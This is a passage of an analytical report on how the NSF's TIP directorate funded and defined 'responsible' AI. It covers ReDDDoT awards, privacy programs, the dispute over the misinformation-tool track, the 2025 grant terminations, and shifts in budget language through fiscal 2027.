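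NSF plans up to 56 hubs, at a total cost of $168 million to $224 million, according to NJIT's *TechAccess*. It intends to choose 10 in the first round, 20 in the second and the rest in the third. The first 30 would cost $30 million a year, more than the $25 million NSF requested for the whole program in fiscal 2027. Other agencies may cover part of the difference. The federal grants listing, *TechAccess*, includes a Labor Department fund for dislocated workers among the programs involved.

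The first round closed on July 16, 2026. NSF set deadlines of January 15 and July 1, 2027, for the other two rounds, so most states will have to wait until at least 2027 for a hub.

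## What "responsible" AI meant at TIP

At TIP, "responsible" usually meant that new technology should benefit the public and that the people it affects should help shape it. The clearest example was ReDDDoT (Responsible Design, Development and Deployment of Technologies), a program that awarded just over $18 million in 2024. NSF also used similar language about making AI systems reliable and protecting national security. TIP does not appear to have funded any research on alignment, which concerns whether advanced AI systems will do what people intend.

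### ReDDDoT

NSF opened the ReDDDoT program to applicants in January 2024, with TIP and five other directorates taking part. In its call for proposals, *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT)* (2024), NSF described a process rather than briefly defining "responsible". Teams were to consider ethical, legal and societal questions, along with "community values", at every stage from the first idea to everyday use.

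NSF listed eleven values that could guide the work, including safety, security, privacy, fairness, inclusion and cultural sensitivity. It did not rank them, so a project on either safety or cultural sensitivity could qualify. Public participation mattered more in practice, because reviewers had to consider how well each team involved the people with a stake in its work. NSF said the program was consistent with section 10398, the CHIPS Act's provision on ethical effects.

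Five philanthropies joined NSF: Pivotal Ventures, the Siegel Family Endowment, the Ford Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and a fund of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. They contributed $4 million through a shared fund, according to Siegel Family Endowment's *Siegel Announces Partnership with New National Science Foundation Program*. NSF planned to award $16 million. If that included the $4 million, the philanthropies paid for a quarter of the program.

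The table compares NSF's plan with the awards it announced in September 2024.

| Award type | Maximum amount | Awards planned | Awards announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning grant | $300,000 over two years | 10 to 12 | 21 |
| Workshop | $75,000 | 8 to 10 | 9 |
| Research coordination network | $500,000 over three to four years | 2 | none |
| Phase 2 project | $1.5 million over three years | 8 to 12 | 14, for eight projects |

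The program funded fewer projects than the 44 teams NSF reported, because universities that work together on a project can each hold a separate award. The 14 Phase 2 awards cover only eight projects. The $1.5 million limit almost certainly applied to each project rather than each award, since 14 awards of that size would have cost $21 million, more than the whole program.

AI appears in the titles of 24 of the 44 awards. Two of the projects show what NSF had in mind:

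- The University of California, Santa Cruz, received a planning grant to work with community groups of people who stutter on speech AI. Speech software can misinterpret pauses and repeated sounds, and people who stutter are well placed to say which errors matter most.
- Columbia, Georgetown, the University of Maryland and the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center shared a Phase 2 project on "participatory" privacy protections for the data used to train AI. The approach is meant to give people a part in deciding how to protect such data.

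Other projects mainly used AI for a public purpose. Vanderbilt planned a generative AI system to train emergency dispatchers, and Rice proposed AI to help people track and respond to several kinds of disaster. For NSF, responsible AI could mean carefully building a useful system as well as checking an existing one for harm.

The program was small by TIP's standards. Even if TIP had paid the full $18 million, it would have spent about $6 million a year over three years, or 1 percent of its fiscal 2024 budget.

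NSF published a second call on April 18, 2025, with $12 million for about 31 awards and a deadline of July 8, according to HigherGov's *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies*. It kept the ethical, legal and societal considerations and still covered AI, biotechnology and disasters. But it replaced the first call's language about empowering "economically disadvantaged and marginalized populations" with language about empowering "all Americans".

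ReDDDoT has probably stopped making new awards. NSF does not appear to have announced any from the second call, and neither of its later AI budget chapters mentions the program. NSF has also archived the 2024 call, but this is weak evidence because a newer call had replaced it. The three-year projects from 2024 could continue into 2027.

### Privacy-preserving data sharing

In 2024 TIP and CISE also started Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing in Practice, a $23 million program with partners in industry and government. It supports methods that let people learn from sensitive data without exposing individual records. One method adds small random errors to published statistics to hide whether a particular person's record is in the data. Another sends the AI model to the data, as in the University of Iowa's hospital project.

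Many of these methods already exist, but organizations find them slow, costly or hard to use. Congress created TIP to help solve this kind of problem. The work is also both responsible and commercially useful, because better privacy tools protect patients and give AI developers access to data they could not otherwise use.

### The track on trust in communication

NSF's most controversial work on trust came from a Convergence Accelerator track called Trust and Authenticity in Communication Systems, which dealt with whether people can trust the information they receive. Some of the projects used AI, but the track was not mainly about AI's reliability.

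NSF chose the first teams in September 2021, six months before it created TIP. According to NSF, it gave $21 million to 28 teams in this track and another on the ocean economy, an average of $750,000 each. NSF said in its funding notice that misinformation threatened the systems people use to find work, get an education and assess security threats. The Convergence Accelerator was part of TIP by the time the second phase began in 2022.

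The projects varied widely. One team held community workshops in Texas and Washington state to design local responses to misinformation, and it won $5 million for a second phase, according to the University of Washington Information School's *‘Co-Designing for Trust’ team receives NSF Convergence Accelerator Phase 2 funding* (2022). Another University of Washington team, which NSF (2021) funded as Verified Information Exchange, worked on tools to help people judge whether information was trustworthy. Other teams built software that social media companies or fact-checkers could use.

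That software drew the attention of House Republicans. On February 6, 2024, the Judiciary Committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government published a staff report accusing NSF of paying for AI censorship tools. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the committee put the spending at nearly $40 million, including $13 million for four projects.

| Project | Recipient | Amount |
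|---|---|---|
| WiseDex | University of Michigan | $750,000 |
| Search Lit | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | $750,000 |
| CourseCorrect | University of Wisconsin–Madison | $5.75 million |
| Co-Insights | Meedan, a nonprofit software company | $5.75 million |

The committee's best evidence was the teams' own statements. The Michigan researchers had promoted WiseDex as a way for social media companies to get critics "off our backs". Meedan told NSF that it used AI to monitor 750,000 blogs and news articles a day. In its slides, it treated "undermining trust in the mainstream media" as a kind of misinformation and gave criticism of the *New York Times* as an example. These statements support the committee's concern that some tools could have encouraged platforms to restrict legitimate political opinion.

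The evidence for actual censorship was much weaker. The Washington Times gave no example of a company removing a post because of an NSF-funded tool, or of an NSF official asking for a removal. The committee's argument was mostly about what fast, automated monitoring could make possible.

NSF handled the criticism badly. In February 2023 Michael Pozmantier, who ran the track, told six universities that NSF was not answering requests from people who wanted to attack its programs, and that it was best for the universities to ignore such requests too. The committee also accused NSF of removing videos and avoiding conservative news outlets. NSF did not immediately respond to the newspaper's questions about the report.

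Much of the public defense came from Democrats in Congress. In *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee Targeting* (2024), a statement from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, three senior members of the House Science Committee called the report a "baseless partisan attack". They said foreign governments were using disinformation against Americans, and that researchers, including students, had received death threats. These are serious points, but the statement did not address the Michigan and Meedan material.

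The University of Washington Information School had earlier described its team's aim as "community-centered solutions", which sounds closer to public education than to content moderation. That team was not one of the four in the newspaper's account, so the description does not rebut the charge against those four.

### The 2025 terminations

The Trump administration adopted much of the critics' position. In April 2025 NSF said it would not support research on combating misinformation that could be used to infringe on Americans' protected speech. The agency also began ending grants that no longer matched its priorities. Granted AI counted 1,752 grants, worth $1.4 billion, that NSF ended across all fields in April and May, and attributed the terminations to the Department of Government Efficiency. Panchanathan, who had signed NSF's statement, resigned on April 24.

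The terminations probably came too late to stop most of the trust track. Its second phase began in fall 2022 and lasted two years, so only projects with extensions or other NSF grants would still have had funding to cut. The new policy did more damage to future work, because a team that had built a tool against misinformation could no longer expect NSF to pay for the next version.

NSF continued to support some research on the social effects of technology. It published the second ReDDDoT call on April 18, the same day as its statement of priorities.

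### How the budget wording changed

NSF's budget requests show a similar change in language. Their AI chapters describe the whole agency, so they are better evidence of what NSF wanted to emphasize than of what TIP funded.

In its fiscal 2025 request, NSF wrote about harnessing AI "responsibly" and listed fairness, ethics, accountability and safety among its concerns. It was following the Biden White House, which had put "trustworthy" AI at the top of its research priorities for that year, according to Axios (2023). The White House had asked agencies to address AI's threats to democracy, safety, privacy, civil rights and economic opportunity.

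In the fiscal 2026 chapter, NSF cited President Trump's order on removing barriers to AI leadership. It still wanted to harness AI, but dropped the word "responsibly". Its remaining concerns were mostly technical: the "explainability and robustness" of AI decisions, meaning whether people can understand them and whether they remain sound in unusual conditions, and software engineering for reliable AI programs.

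For fiscal 2027, NSF changed the phrase to "interpretability, control and robustness". The same three terms appear together in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which the chapter cites. Interpretability research examines how an AI system reaches its outputs. NSF does not say whether "control" refers to research on keeping advanced AI from acting against its operators' wishes or has its ordinary engineering meaning of steering a machine.

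One missing adverb is weak evidence on its own. The fiscal 2026 overview apparently still promised to advance "the frontiers of trustworthy AI" and named ethics as a relevant field, although the passage comes from a repost on ragu.meadow.cafe. The fiscal 2027 request referred to the "responsible use of living organisms" in biotechnology. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Strategy*, which covers the agency's own use of AI, still promised "ethical" and "transparent" systems as late as June 2026.

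TIP's own chapter for fiscal 2026 was much more openly about competition. NSF said the directorate would advance "American technological supremacy, national security, and community flourishing" and fund technology in ways that "out-compete foreign adversaries". The chapter does not mention ethics, fairness or ReDDDoT.

In September 2026, the vocabulary changed again when an executive order directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The order did not change AI's legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). NSF pages now use the new label, which covers ordinary machine learning as well as the most advanced systems, so a "Super Intelligence" program at NSF need not involve AI that surpasses people.

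### Three meanings of "responsible"

TIP's projects fit three different ideas of responsibility, and a project can satisfy one of them while failing another.

**Social benefit and public participation.** ReDDDoT and the community workshops on misinformation fit this meaning best. TIP spent significant money on this kind of work, and reviewers of ReDDDoT proposals had to judge how well teams involved other people. It is much less certain that participation changed the technology, because a planning grant can pay for meetings with a community group without giving that group any power over the final design.

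**Technical reliability** is the meaning of "responsible" closest to NSF's recent budget language, but there is less evidence of TIP's work on it. Companies can apply for small-business awards under a "trustworthy AI" subtopic, though NSF does not report how many win. The most relevant large investment would be the planned AI test beds. But in its fiscal 2026 chapter, NSF emphasized using them to develop new AI capabilities, so independent safety testing may be only a small part of the work.

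**Protection of national security.** The clearest example, though it has little to do with AI, is the $25 million NSF gave five Convergence Accelerator teams to help military and government users communicate securely over 5G networks, including networks they do not control. Those awards totaled more than the first round of ReDDDoT. *AI Impacts*, an NSF fact sheet on its investments, also links AI itself to security, saying that NSF's AI programs advance "discovery, economic competitiveness and national security".

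The dispute over misinformation shows why these meanings should be kept separate. House Republicans objected to the AI tools partly because they could work quickly and on a large scale. Greater accuracy would have made the tools more technically reliable, but it would not have settled who should decide what counts as misinformation.

### Does competitiveness help or crowd out responsible AI?

The two goals arguably support each other. Hospitals, banks and government agencies are less likely to buy AI systems that leak data or fail without warning, so a country that makes dependable systems should sell more of them and get more use from them at home. The Trump administration has accepted a version of this argument. It titled its instructions to agencies on using AI, which NSF cites in its AI policy, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

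On this view, TIP is a sensible home for work on trustworthy AI because it can help companies build safeguards into products from the start. The privacy program is a good example. One of ReDDDoT's goals was to speed up "societal and economic benefits" while reducing harm.

The opposing argument is that buyers pay only for the kinds of trust they need themselves. *Leadership Conference Comments to National Science Foundation on National AI R&D Strategy*, from a US civil rights coalition, gives the example of AI plagiarism detectors, which disproportionately flagged non-native English speakers. Schools buy this software, but students suffer from its mistakes. A school might not notice the problem, or might not pay extra to fix it, so the developer has little commercial reason to look for it.

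A directorate that selects projects partly for their commercial potential could easily neglect this kind of research, as well as work whose main result is a warning not to use a product. NSF seems to recognize the general problem. In its fiscal 2026 and 2027 AI chapters, it said that AI should serve broad public interests and not follow "near-term market forces" alone. But it used the point to justify basic research, which is mainly the job of other directorates.

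TIP's record better supports the second argument. Its main program on social effects was small, drew on philanthropic money and has apparently stalled. The change of administration also affected the program, so this does not prove that the commercial mission was to blame. Still, safeguards that customers want fit naturally into TIP's larger programs, while research on harms to people who are not customers has depended mostly on special programs that NSF can easily drop.

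### Catastrophic risk and alignment

Among the ReDDDoT and trust-track awards, the one that came closest to addressing catastrophic AI risk funded a Texas A&M workshop on AI and biosecurity. NSF limited workshop awards to $75,000, about 0.4 percent of ReDDDoT's first round. The workshop's title covers both opportunities and risks, so the award was only partly about preventing harm.

No known TIP award deals with the alignment of advanced models. A small company could have done related work under the "trustworthy AI" subtopic, but that work would be hard to find because the TIP Investment Explorer has no separate topic for AI safety. TIP has not announced a large alignment program, which would be much easier to find. CISE, by contrast, started Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023 with the funder Open Philanthropy to support basic research on the safety of AI systems that learn from data.
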